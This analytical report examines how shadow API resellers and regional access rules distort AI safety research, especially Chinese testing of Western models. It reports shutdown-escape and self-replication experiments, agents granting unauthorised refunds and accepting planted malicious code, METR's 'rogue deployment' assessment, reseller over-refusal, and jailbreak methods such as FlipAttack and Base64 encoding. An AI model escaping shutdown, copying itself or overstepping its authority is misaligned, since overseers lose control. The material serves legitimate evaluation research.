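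The auditors began with papers accepted in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and ACL, a conference on language processing. Of these, 2,113 had public code. The auditors found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 (23%) called at least one shadow API.

They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the same addresses, collected any new shadow APIs in the code, and repeated the search until it produced nothing new. This gave them 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in regions such as China, where the developers restrict access.

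The 23% is a better guide to how common the practice is than the 187 papers, because the search that found those papers collected only users of shadow APIs, with no count of papers that didn't use them. But 92 projects is a small sample, and both conferences chose their papers before OpenAI's block of July 2024, so the share may have risen since. Public code also shows only which address a program calls, and the published results may have come from a different one.

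Individuals who hadn't disclosed a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the auditors finished writing. A laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university had set up one of the 15, although an individual received the payments. That service's catalogue listed some of the models as coming from unknown sources.

### Fingerprinting

Between September and December 2025, the auditors tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H. They bought access to the same eight models from each service (three OpenAI models, three Google models and two DeepSeek models), for a total of 24 endpoints. They put the same questions to the developers' official APIs for comparison.

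The testers used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to identify the models. It sends a fixed set of questions, converts the style and content of the replies into numbers, and measures how far those numbers are from the stored profiles of 60 known models. The model with the closest profile is the most likely match. Replies from the official GPT-5 were at a distance of about 13 from the GPT-5 profile. Replies that service E sold as GPT-5 were closest to the profile of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from Zhipu, at a distance of 23.5.

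An endpoint failed if its closest profile belonged to a different model, and 11 of the 24 failed. Another three matched the right model, but their replies were more than 1.25 times as far from its profile as the official replies were.

| Model sold | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
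| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |

Some of these failures look like cheating, such as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model sold as GPT-4o-mini at 9% above the official price. But in four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one the customer had paid for, and an operator has no obvious reason to sell GPT-5 at the price of GPT-5-mini. The tool may have misidentified closely related models in some of these cases.

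The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is also somewhat doubtful. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, the supposed GPT-5 from services A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one. A model with 9 billion parameters should do far worse. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved 3.33% of the problems when the auditors tested it. LLMmap can only identify models in its collection, so customers most likely received either some other strong model or GPT-5 with something changed around it, both of which differ from what the official endpoint delivers.

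An ordinary benchmark can fail to detect that a reseller has substituted a different model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% and the official GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61%. The two models differed clearly only on AIME, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

### Comparing two sets of replies

The auditors' other test doesn't try to name the model. It asks whether the official endpoint and the reseller produce replies with the same statistical pattern. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the method, which works like this:

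1. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to both endpoints.
2. A program compares the replies to each prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which the two texts agree.
3. It averages this similarity for pairs of official replies, for pairs of reseller replies, and for mixed pairs.

Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the averages are 0.50 for the official pairs, 0.48 for the reseller pairs and 0.35 for the mixed pairs. The distance between the two endpoints is then:

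0.50 + 0.48 − (2 × 0.35) = 0.28

If one model had written everything, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. To check whether chance could produce 0.28, the program randomly splits all the replies into two groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only four of the splits reach 0.28, chance is a poor explanation, and the auditor concludes that the endpoints differ. The usual threshold is 5%, or 50 splits in 1,000.

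In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints for Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and found that 11 didn't match the parameters Meta had published. These endpoints belonged to ordinary hosting companies, so even using a documented access route doesn't guarantee that the model is unaltered.

Zhang and colleagues ran 66 comparisons of this kind, and the test found a difference in 40. It found one for Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services on both sets of harmful requests.

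### How often the tests are wrong

The auditors checked both methods on six endpoints they had set up themselves. Three served the named model and three served a substitute, such as GLM-4-9B under the name GPT-5.

| Method | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting (LLMmap) | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Comparison of replies | 4.67% | 18.67% |

With a false-alarm rate of 3%, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so the 11 failures can't all be errors. In the trial, fingerprinting also distinguished between two closely related models, Gemini-2.0-flash and Gemini-2.5-flash, with 96% accuracy. But the trial covered only three of the eight models, so the error rates for others, such as GPT-5-mini, may differ.

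Comparing replies can also mistake a change in the system prompt, the instructions that a service places before the user's text, for a change of model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by other researchers at CISPA, showed this by changing only the system prompt on five open-weight models. It used three prompts: a single blank space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service script of about 50 tokens. The test reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, including three of the five that used the blank space.

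Some of the 40 differences in the earlier audit may therefore come from instructions added to the right model, not from a different model. The distinction matters a good deal for an accusation of fraud but much less for a safety test, because a hidden instruction to be polite and stay on topic can also change how often a model refuses. The researcher would then attribute the refusals to the developer's training.

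Wang and colleagues tell models apart by how they choose tools as agents, a method meant to withstand added instructions. They give the model a task, such as sending an email, and several tools that would do it equally well, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and changing the system prompt seldom alters them. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised one false alarm in the 15 cases with altered system prompts.

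They also used it on nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter, a routing platform that discloses its suppliers, and all nine matched the official endpoints. This is the best evidence so far that a documented intermediary can be reliable enough for research, though it covers only one platform and one developer.

### A correct fingerprint and a broken model

Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test at all three shadow APIs but still gave the worst results in the audit. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, it scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. On legal questions, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the shadow APIs than through Google's.

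Zhang and colleagues suspect, but couldn't confirm, that the operators served the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply limited to save money. This would ruin the answers to hard questions without changing the style of the replies. The three services each agreed with the official API on 49.6% or 49.7% of the medical questions. Independent operators would be unlikely to match so closely by chance, so the three may have shared a supplier or a fault in the software that translates requests for Gemini.

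*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to check whether an API delivers the reasoning effort a customer has paid for. The method doesn't need an official endpoint for comparison.

### How a reseller makes a model look safer

The auditors sent harmful requests from two standard collections, JailbreakBench and AdvBench, and disguised them with four known attacks. A judge model scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1. One attack, FlipAttack, consists of writing the request backwards and adding an instruction to decode it. Under this attack, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 on JailbreakBench through Google's API and about 0.67 through the three resellers.

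JailbreakBench contains 100 requests. For simplicity, suppose the model either answers a request completely, which scores 1, or refuses, which scores 0:

| | Official API | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 90 | 67 |
| Refusals | 10 | 33 |

A team that tested Gemini through a reseller would report that it resists a third of these attacks, when it really resists a tenth. If the team also tested another model through an official endpoint and found that it resists a fifth, the team would wrongly rank Gemini as the safer of the two. A company that relied on this ranking could choose the less safe model for its customers.

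Gemini's lower score may come mostly from useless answers rather than refusals, since a judge gives both a low score. A model has to decode the reversed text before it can help, and with its reasoning turned off, Gemini may have misread many of the requests and replied with nonsense. The auditors published only the combined score, so this is a guess, but it fits the sharp drop in performance on the medical questions. If the guess is right, the model looked safer through the reseller because it had become less competent.

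Other faults could have the same effect. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) held 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o through ten commercial gateways, which work much like routing platforms. Near the end, they asked the model to recall something from earlier in the conversation. The model did so in all five conversations through the official API but in only one of five through one gateway, perhaps because that gateway had cut the early messages to save tokens. Attacks that lead a model towards a harmful answer over many turns would fail through such a gateway, and the researcher would attribute the failure to the model's safeguards.

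### How a reseller makes a model look more dangerous

The opposite error occurs when the substitute has weaker safeguards than the model it replaces. Under an attack that encodes requests in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 on JailbreakBench through the official API and 0.04 through service A. On AdvBench, the scores were 0.01 and 0.05.

The fivefold increase is small in absolute terms and could be noise. The auditors used 50 requests from AdvBench, so a score of 0.05 is equivalent to two and a half complete answers, compared with half an answer for the official API. The drop in Gemini's score is much stronger evidence that resellers distort safety tests.

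Even so, a modest amount of substitution could produce a large error of this kind. Suppose a closed model scores 0.02 under some attack and a cheap substitute scores 0.60. If the operator sends one request in ten to the substitute, the team measures:

(0.90 × 0.02) + (0.10 × 0.60) = 0.078

The closed model would seem almost four times as vulnerable as it is. The team would have transcripts of dangerous answers labeled with the closed model's name, and might publish them as proof that the attack works. The developer would then spend time looking for a weakness that its model doesn't have.

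Substitution is hardest to detect when only some of the replies come from a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed replies from Llama models with replies from compressed versions of the same models. When a fifth of the replies came from the compressed version, comparing replies detected the substitution no better than chance.

Cai and colleagues also showed that an operator could easily defeat simpler checks. Asking a model its name is nearly useless, because an operator can add an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" to the system prompt. An operator could also recognise questions from well-known benchmarks and send only those to the real model. A safety team would then get correct results on a public benchmark such as JailbreakBench but false results on its own new questions, which are usually the main focus of the study.

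Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, chips that can certify which software and model they are running. In their trial with a small Llama model, this slowed a busy server by less than 3%. But the company that runs the model has to install the hardware, and a company that substitutes models would not want to.

### What the audit leaves open

Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 services in depth and don't extend their results to the other 14. Their safety tests covered three models. The researchers could compare replies but couldn't see where a request went, so a fingerprint that points to another model is strong evidence but not proof.

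The auditors also did not establish that any operator meant to deceive. Service E bought from more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of its offers as unstable or of reduced quality. The auditors chose only offers that E described as official. An operator like this may have been cheated by its own supplier and passed on the wrong model in good faith, but the effect on the customer's results is the same.

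The audit also covers only one autumn. Operators change suppliers often, and the models it covers are now more than a year old. Two later studies suggest that the problem has lasted. Lin and colleagues trained a program to recognise individual models from their replies. It correctly identified 97% of replies from the official GPT-5. Among gateways that offered GPT-5, the share of replies it identified as GPT-5 ranged from 13% to 97%.

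The newest audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that the real models answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price gave significantly different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more.

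This gap between cheap and expensive services could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy across their 24 endpoints, but that sample is too small to rule one out. Even an expensive service may not provide the model it names.

Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven switched between suspicious and clean. Several of these had been close to the threshold, but one reseller that had matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round fell 25 percentage points behind it in the second. A team that checked this reseller before a month-long study could have collected bad data for half of the study.

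In the second round of tests, one reseller's Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless questions, while the official model refused one. A safety researcher who measured over-caution through that service would have greatly overestimated Claude's. Five resellers also reported thousands more input tokens than the official API did for the same request, in one case about 60,000 more. Hidden instructions or false accounting could explain the difference.

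Wu and colleagues tested from the United States and included only services with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal. Most of the services Zhang and colleagues identified took payment through the Chinese systems Alipay and WeChat. The transfer stations that a student in Beijing would use may therefore perform better or worse than the ones Wu and colleagues tested.

### A checklist for researchers

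Zhang and colleagues recommend official access wherever researchers can get it. For those who can't, they suggest treating a shadow API as an instrument nobody has calibrated. Before collecting data, the researcher should put the endpoint through four checks and reject it if it fails any of them:

- **Fingerprint:** Send at least 24 LLMmap questions. The closest match must be the claimed model, at no more than 1.25 times the official distance.
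- **Comparison of replies:** Test whether the outputs differ from the official ones, with the significance level fixed in advance.
- **Stability:** Run a benchmark in at least three separate sessions. Accuracy should have a standard deviation of no more than 5%, and response times a standard deviation of no more than 15% of their average.
- **Operator:** Confirm that a registered legal entity runs the service.

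During the study, the researcher should repeat a few fingerprint questions every day or every few thousand requests. The paper should give the full endpoint address, model version, dates and price tier, and report the results of the checks and of at least three runs. The researcher should also publish the raw replies with their response times and token counts, so others can look for a substitution later.

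Most of this is sensible, but a team that followed it to the letter would run into trouble. Daily checks produce false alarms. If each one wrongly flags an honest endpoint 3% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day study is:

1 − 0.97³⁰ = 0.60

A team should therefore decide beforehand how to respond to a failure, for example by pausing and repeating the check with more questions. The limit on response times also looks too strict. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o's response times on the official API varied by 35% to 67% of their average, depending on the type of question, so even the official endpoint would probably fail.

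Only two of the 17 services in the audit disclosed a legal entity, so the check on the operator would exclude almost all of them. Following the checklist strictly would rule out nearly all shadow APIs.

A bigger obstacle for researchers in China is that both the fingerprint distance and the comparison of replies require trustworthy official replies, and a team with ready access to those would hardly need the reseller. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from universities in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, offers a partial solution, which is to ask a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number, a letter or a colour. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern of choices identifies the model. A check takes 250 requests and costs less than five US cents.

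The official half of that comparison can be stored and reused, so a colleague in a supported country could collect it once and a team in Shenzhen could then check its reseller against it every day. The colleague would have to collect it again whenever the developer updated the model. Miao and colleagues also found that a change in settings alone can make an endpoint fail even when it serves the model it names, so both sides would need to use identical settings.

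None of this corrects the papers already in print. Zhang and colleagues have begun writing to the authors, suggesting that they check the endpoint or repeat the affected experiments on an official one. They published only totals to protect the authors' reputations, so readers can't tell which of the 187 papers are involved. The auditors estimate that redoing 30% of the papers would cost $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for researchers' time. That is a small sum for 56 papers, but an author in Beijing would first have to find a permitted way to use the official model.

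## How Chinese testing of Western models is affected

Chinese laboratories still test GPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes within two months of a model's release. They disclose much less about how they accessed the models.

### What the main evaluations cover

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the fullest results. Liu and colleagues finished testing for the 2025 edition of the laboratory's risk report on 10 July 2025, and for the 2026 edition on 31 January 2026. Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers more developers, and *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises its first findings.

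The table shows the age of each closed Western model when testing ended, counted from the date in the model's name or, if there is none, from its release. The laboratory may have run its tests earlier, so these ages are upper limits.

| Evaluation | Closed Western models and their age | Main result | Access route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 edition | Gemini 2.5 Flash (51 days), Claude Sonnet 4 (57), o4-mini (85), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141), GPT-4o (232) | No model crossed a "red line" in seven areas of risk | Developers' official APIs; account holder not named |
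| Liu and colleagues, 2026 edition, main tests | GPT-5.2 (51 days), Gemini 3 Pro (74), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (124), Grok-4 (206) | Claude had the highest hacking score, 0.335 out of 1 | Not stated |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 edition, self-replication test | The five models from 2025 (8 to 14 months) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped a shutdown in 70% of runs | Not stated |
| *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4-mini and others (about three months at most for Claude) | Only the GPT and Claude families always scored above 80 against jailbreaks | Not stated |

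The newest closed Western model was 51 days old in both editions, even though Anthropic extended its ban to all Chinese-controlled organisations between the two. The newest Chinese model in the 2026 edition, ByteDance's Doubao, was 34 days old, so the laboratory wasn't much quicker to test a model from its own country.

The hacking score comes from PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated targets. Seventeen are single servers with a known flaw. Seven are networks that usually mix vulnerable machines with safe ones, and five require the agent to break into one machine to reach the next. The last three sit behind a firewall. Claude's score is a weighted sum of its results on the four groups:

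(0.2 × 0.59) + (0.3 × 0.37) + (0.3 × 0.133) + (0.2 × 0.333) ≈ 0.335

GPT-5.2 came second with 0.280, and Alibaba's Qwen3-max was the best Chinese model with 0.190. Liu and colleagues wrote that no model got past a firewall, but their scores include one success each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1.

In another test, agents searched GitHub for useful code, and the testers planted malicious code in what they would find. Every model accepted the malicious code in 82% to 95% of the 371 cases. When the testers added a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe, the rate fell to about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude and to 21% for GPT-5.2. It was still 70% for Grok-4 and between 60% and 89% for the six Chinese models. A Chinese developer that tested only Chinese models might conclude that such reminders hardly work.

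Concordia AI's results also favour OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that block Chinese users. On its jailbreak test, where higher scores mean better resistance, GPT and Claude models stayed above 80 throughout, while only 40% of all models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had no influence on these results. Concordia AI's report for the first quarter, published on 29 May 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

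### The missing access route

For the 2025 edition, Liu and colleagues reached closed models only through the developers' official APIs. They didn't say who held the accounts or where the requests came from. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all excluded mainland China by then, so the laboratory presumably used a cloud distributor, a partner abroad, special permission or a connection that broke the developers' terms.

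The 2026 edition doesn't state how the laboratory accessed the models. Anthropic's ownership rule was almost five months old when testing ended, so even an office in Singapore would have needed Anthropic's permission to use Claude. The laboratory may have had that permission. It may also have used the same official APIs as before and not thought it necessary to say so again.

Grok-4 broke into only one of the 17 single servers, fewer than Seed-OSS-36B, a much smaller open-weight model from ByteDance. Knowing how the researchers accessed Grok-4 would make this result easier to interpret. The model may have refused the task, the software connecting it to its tools may have failed, or a reseller may have supplied a different model.

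The other result comes from a customer-service test in which agents remembered which past actions had earned good ratings, and many learned to offer unauthorised refunds. Claude never acted unsafely, while the other ten models did so in at least 90% of cases. This may reflect better training, but a reseller's hidden instructions can also make a model more cautious, and readers can't rule that out.

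The route could also affect the Chinese models' results, because the laboratory used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the customer-service and malicious-code tests. If an altered version of Gemini judged them, every score on those tests could be wrong, including those of models the laboratory ran on its own computers.

Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write reasoning for 9,566 records of human behaviour, then trained two Qwen models on the result to make them harder to manipulate. The training cut the average shift in the smaller model's opinions by 62%. This is small-scale distillation for a safety purpose. A developer that bans all training on its outputs would block this work along with Alibaba's campaigns.

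### What open-weight models can show

Fudan University's best-known safety experiments did not depend on access to Western APIs because they used open-weight models. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues instructed agents built on two of these models to copy themselves. The agent using Meta's Llama-3.1-70B produced a working copy in 50% of trials, and the one using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in 90%.

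Open-weight models suit this experiment because the agent can copy the model's parameters. An agent that calls a closed model through an API can normally copy only the program that sends the requests, and the developer can disable all of those copies by cancelling the key.

Liu and colleagues included closed models in their self-replication test. They told each agent to keep a service running while another program kept shutting down its copies. To succeed, the agent had to set up a new deployment that this program could not reach. Their published commands install a software package labelled "api-mode", which suggests that the agents copied the agent software and not the model. The test still measures whether a model will try to escape a shutdown, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude could steal its own parameters.

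Results from open-weight models support some conclusions about closed ones. If a 70-billion-parameter model can copy itself, a stronger closed model with access to its own weights probably could too. But these results can't show whether the closed model would copy itself or refuse.

Models with similar skills can behave very differently. In the shutdown test, Mistral's small open-weight model launched new copies in every run but never escaped, while DeepSeek-V3 escaped in 50% of runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70% of runs without extended reasoning and 40% with it. All the rates are multiples of 10%, so each model may have had only ten runs, and differences of this size could be due to chance. But researchers could not have predicted Claude's result from those of the open-weight models.

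Concordia AI found that open-weight and closed models were broadly similar in ability and safety across the market, except in biology, where open-weight models scored lower. The most capable models were mostly closed. A Chinese team limited to open-weight models can therefore learn a good deal about typical risks but much less about the newest ones.

### Missing, late and outdated tests

It is easier to find gaps in Chinese testing than to establish what caused them.

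The clearest gap is in an experiment with OpenClaw. Liu and colleagues let agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours, and watched whether they rewrote their own instructions. They then gave several models one agent's rewritten instructions and tried to trick them with 30 hidden commands. The attacks succeeded less often with the rewritten instructions, and the success rate for one Qwen model fell from 53% to 33%. Liu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and said "practical constraints" kept them from testing closed ones. Restricted access may have been one of those constraints, but so may cost or the risk that a developer would close the account.

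There is better evidence that Chinese groups test models later than approved testers do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists outside groups that tested models before their release, including the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which checked for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory's results covered models that the public had already been using for weeks or months.

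A delay of a few months can matter. In January 2026, the laboratory's tests pointed to a low risk of advanced autonomous cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Chinese groups couldn't use it, and neither could most researchers elsewhere.

The self-replication test in the 2026 edition is the best example of a test on old models. It used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the same report covers GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But its open-weight models were just as old, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen from early 2025. No foreign company could have kept newer Chinese models from the laboratory. The laboratory probably reused the models from its earlier experiment so that it could compare the results.

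The CISPA audit documented the use of unverified endpoints in research from restricted regions. It is not known whether the evaluations in the table used any. The 2025 edition's statement about official APIs is evidence that they were not used that year.

### Deeper access

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on data containing errors to see whether this made the models dishonest in other areas. They mixed good training examples with bad medical advice. The dishonesty rate of a large Qwen model rose by about 30 percentage points when only 1% of the data was bad. All four models in this experiment were open-weight, and three were Chinese.

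The team that first described this effect, in early 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o through a paid OpenAI service. A researcher in London could buy that service, but one in Shanghai couldn't buy it directly from OpenAI. The regional rule clearly matters here, although the laboratory may have preferred open-weight models anyway because they allow more control.

Approved testers can go much further. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI risks, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received confidential information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that the companies' own AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without any human knowing.

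Neither a Chinese laboratory nor a university in Paris can investigate that question with an ordinary API key. Lifting the regional rules would give Chinese groups the same access as any paying customer, but they would still need a developer's trust and a separate agreement to work as METR does.

According to the Future of Life Institute, some outside evaluators who test models by agreement with the developer can publish their findings only after the company has reviewed them and possibly removed parts. Chinese teams that test a public model without the developer's help don't have to go through this review.

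### Price and payment

Some gaps in testing may have more to do with price than with regional restrictions. The 2025 edition covered Claude Sonnet 4 but not the stronger Opus 4, o4-mini but not o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Pro. The laboratory chose the cheaper model in all three cases, and Opus 4 cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 4. Anthropic's rules bar access to both models, so they can't be why the laboratory tested only Sonnet 4.

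PACEbench gives an idea of what a large test costs. Each agent gets up to five attempts at each target, with at most 80 steps for the single servers and 150 for everything else:

(17 × 5 × 80) + (15 × 5 × 150) = 18,050 requests per model

If the average request contains 10,000 tokens of earlier commands and results, the test uses about 180 million input tokens. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's price of $3 per million, these cost roughly $540, and the replies add a smaller amount. A government-backed laboratory can easily afford this, but a doctoral student testing ten models may not be able to, in China or elsewhere.

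Payment problems are harder than price problems to separate from the regional rules. A research grant would cover a Chinese student's API fees, but OpenAI would still refuse the student's Chinese card.

### ChatGPT in science before the 2024 block

*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) measured how well regional restrictions kept scientists from using ChatGPT. The study examined the abstracts of about 340,000 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Its data run from March 2019 to March 2024, ending before OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China.

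The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before its release. They then trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve" and "intricate". The program flagged 2% to 4.5% of pre-ChatGPT abstracts, a rough estimate of its false-alarm rate. That rate was similar for countries with and without legal access to ChatGPT.

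By August 2023, the program detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where OpenAI allowed access. After adjusting for subject and month, Bao and colleagues found that use was 7.9 percentage points higher in countries without legal access in biology and medicine preprints, and 2.2 points higher in a second collection that was mostly physics, mathematics and computer science. They found no significant difference in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The gap opened before Baidu released its rival chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public in China at the end of August 2023.

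Chinese scientists may have had more reason to use ChatGPT because they write in a foreign language, so the restrictions could have reduced their use from an even higher level. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since scientists in China and South Korea may differ in other ways.

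The study appeared in *Quantitative Science Studies* in 2025, according to Price's notice *Where There's a Will There's a Way* (2025). It is good evidence that the early restrictions didn't stop scientists from using ChatGPT to write. Safety testing is different because a test like PACEbench takes thousands of requests to a model whose identity the researcher must be able to prove. Polishing an abstract takes only one message from a borrowed account, and it hardly matters which model replies.

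### What American testers can do with Chinese models

American testers face far fewer obstacles when testing Chinese models. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI examined three open-weight DeepSeek models on its own servers. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to run its test, and it could still repeat the test in five years. It also tests some closed American models before release, so it can compare the two countries' models in a way that no Chinese body can.

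If Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that GPT complied with 94% of malicious requests, OpenAI could reasonably question whether the replies came from GPT. DeepSeek can't raise that objection to tests of its models, because anyone can download the same model and check.

The difference in access comes partly from what companies choose to publish. Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-5.2, while researchers in China can download Google's Gemma as easily as Americans can download DeepSeek. American testers also need the developer's service to test a closed Chinese model such as Doubao. But most leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, while the strongest American models are closed, so regional restrictions mainly affect testers in China.

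### Beijing's talks on limiting foreign access

The Chinese government has considered its own restrictions on overseas access to China's top models. The News International reported in July 2026 that the commerce ministry had spent a month meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, and that the talks covered models the companies hadn't yet released. Officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of advanced technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). American models such as Mythos had added to their concern.

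The limits could apply to both open-weight and closed models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). They might cover only future models, or never take effect. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and limiting who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

The talks don't appear to have led to a published restriction by early December 2026. Z.AI's part in the November framework by Tse and colleagues suggests the company still expected to release open-weight models, although it could have taken part without knowing what the government would decide.

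A limit on foreign access to closed Chinese models would be fairly easy to enforce, because Alibaba or ByteDance could block foreign users much as OpenAI blocks Chinese ones. It would affect only the smaller part of Western research on Chinese models that relies on the developers' own services.

A limit on open-weight models would do much more damage. CAISI could keep the copies it already has, but it would have no official way to obtain new ones. A developer could not publish a model's parameters only for people in China, since any of them could send a copy abroad. The government would therefore have to stop publication altogether, and Chinese universities would then also need special permission to study the models.

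## What joint Chinese–Western studies lose, and what could replace it

A Chinese group that can't query GPT may have a British partner who can. Such partnerships are common in AI research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that since 2017 American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

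That count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it ends before OpenAI's block and Anthropic's ownership rule. It also doesn't show which partner queried a model. Joint papers that say who held the account are hard to find, as are researchers' first-hand descriptions of how the restrictions affected a shared project. Nobody appears to have measured what joint studies lose, so the losses below are inferred from a hypothetical study and the developers' terms.

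### An invented study

Suppose a university group in Beijing and another in Manchester want to know how often attacks written in Chinese get past GPT's safeguards. The Beijing group knows how Chinese internet users disguise forbidden words. The Manchester group has run large evaluations before and has an OpenAI account. They write 200 harmful requests, send each one plain and with five different attacks, and repeat everything three times:

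200 × (1 + 5) × 3 = 3,600 requests

At 1,000 tokens per request and an assumed $10 per million tokens, this costs $36, so money is not the obstacle. The table compares how the study would run if OpenAI gave both groups access with how it has to run now.

| Stage | Both groups have access | Only Manchester has access |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Beijing writes the requests | No change |
| Pilot run | The author of a request sees the reply in seconds | The reply goes to Beijing first, or someone in Manchester has to interpret it |
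| Adapting the attacks | About 10 hours of work | Up to six weeks |
| Judging | Both groups can run any judge model | Beijing can score stored replies but can't run a closed judge |
| Replication | Two runs from separate accounts | One account, however many runs |
| Disclosure | Beijing can test OpenAI's fix | Manchester tests the fix for Beijing |

### Design and pilot runs

Researchers in Beijing can do most of the design work without access to any model. Their contribution is hard to replace because, as *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) argues in presenting a new Chinese test, a translated English test cannot fully capture the linguistic, cultural and regulatory side of safety in Chinese. For example, a common way to disguise a word in Chinese is to replace it with one that sounds similar. Internet users have long written 河蟹 (héxiè, "river crab") for 和谐 (héxié, "harmony"), which is itself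 slang for censorship. Someone translating an English test would be unlikely to think of this substitution.

The groups then try about 100 requests to find faults. GPT might take a disguised word literally and reply with a paragraph about shellfish. The reply is harmless, so a judge would credit GPT's safeguards, although the model had misunderstood the request. The person who wrote the request would notice the mistake immediately and could fix the wording, but a Manchester researcher who doesn't know the slang might miss it.

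Direct access to the model also helps researchers recognise faults in the software. *PACEbench* (2025), which describes the hacking test that Shanghai AI Laboratory used, reports that GPT-5 and GPT-4o sometimes returned empty plans when words like "attack" appeared too often. Someone watching the test run would probably recognise these as refusals, but a partner who received only the scores could mistake them for a lack of skill.

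### Adapting the attacks

Access matters most when a person is improving an attack by hand. The attacker reads a refusal, guesses what triggered it, changes the wording and tries again. If a round takes 20 minutes and a good attack takes 30 rounds, someone with direct access needs:

30 × 20 minutes = 10 hours

Without access, the Beijing group sends its new wording to the Manchester group at the end of the day. Manchester is eight hours behind in winter, so the group there runs the request while it is night in Beijing and returns the reply by morning. At one round per working day, 30 rounds take six weeks.

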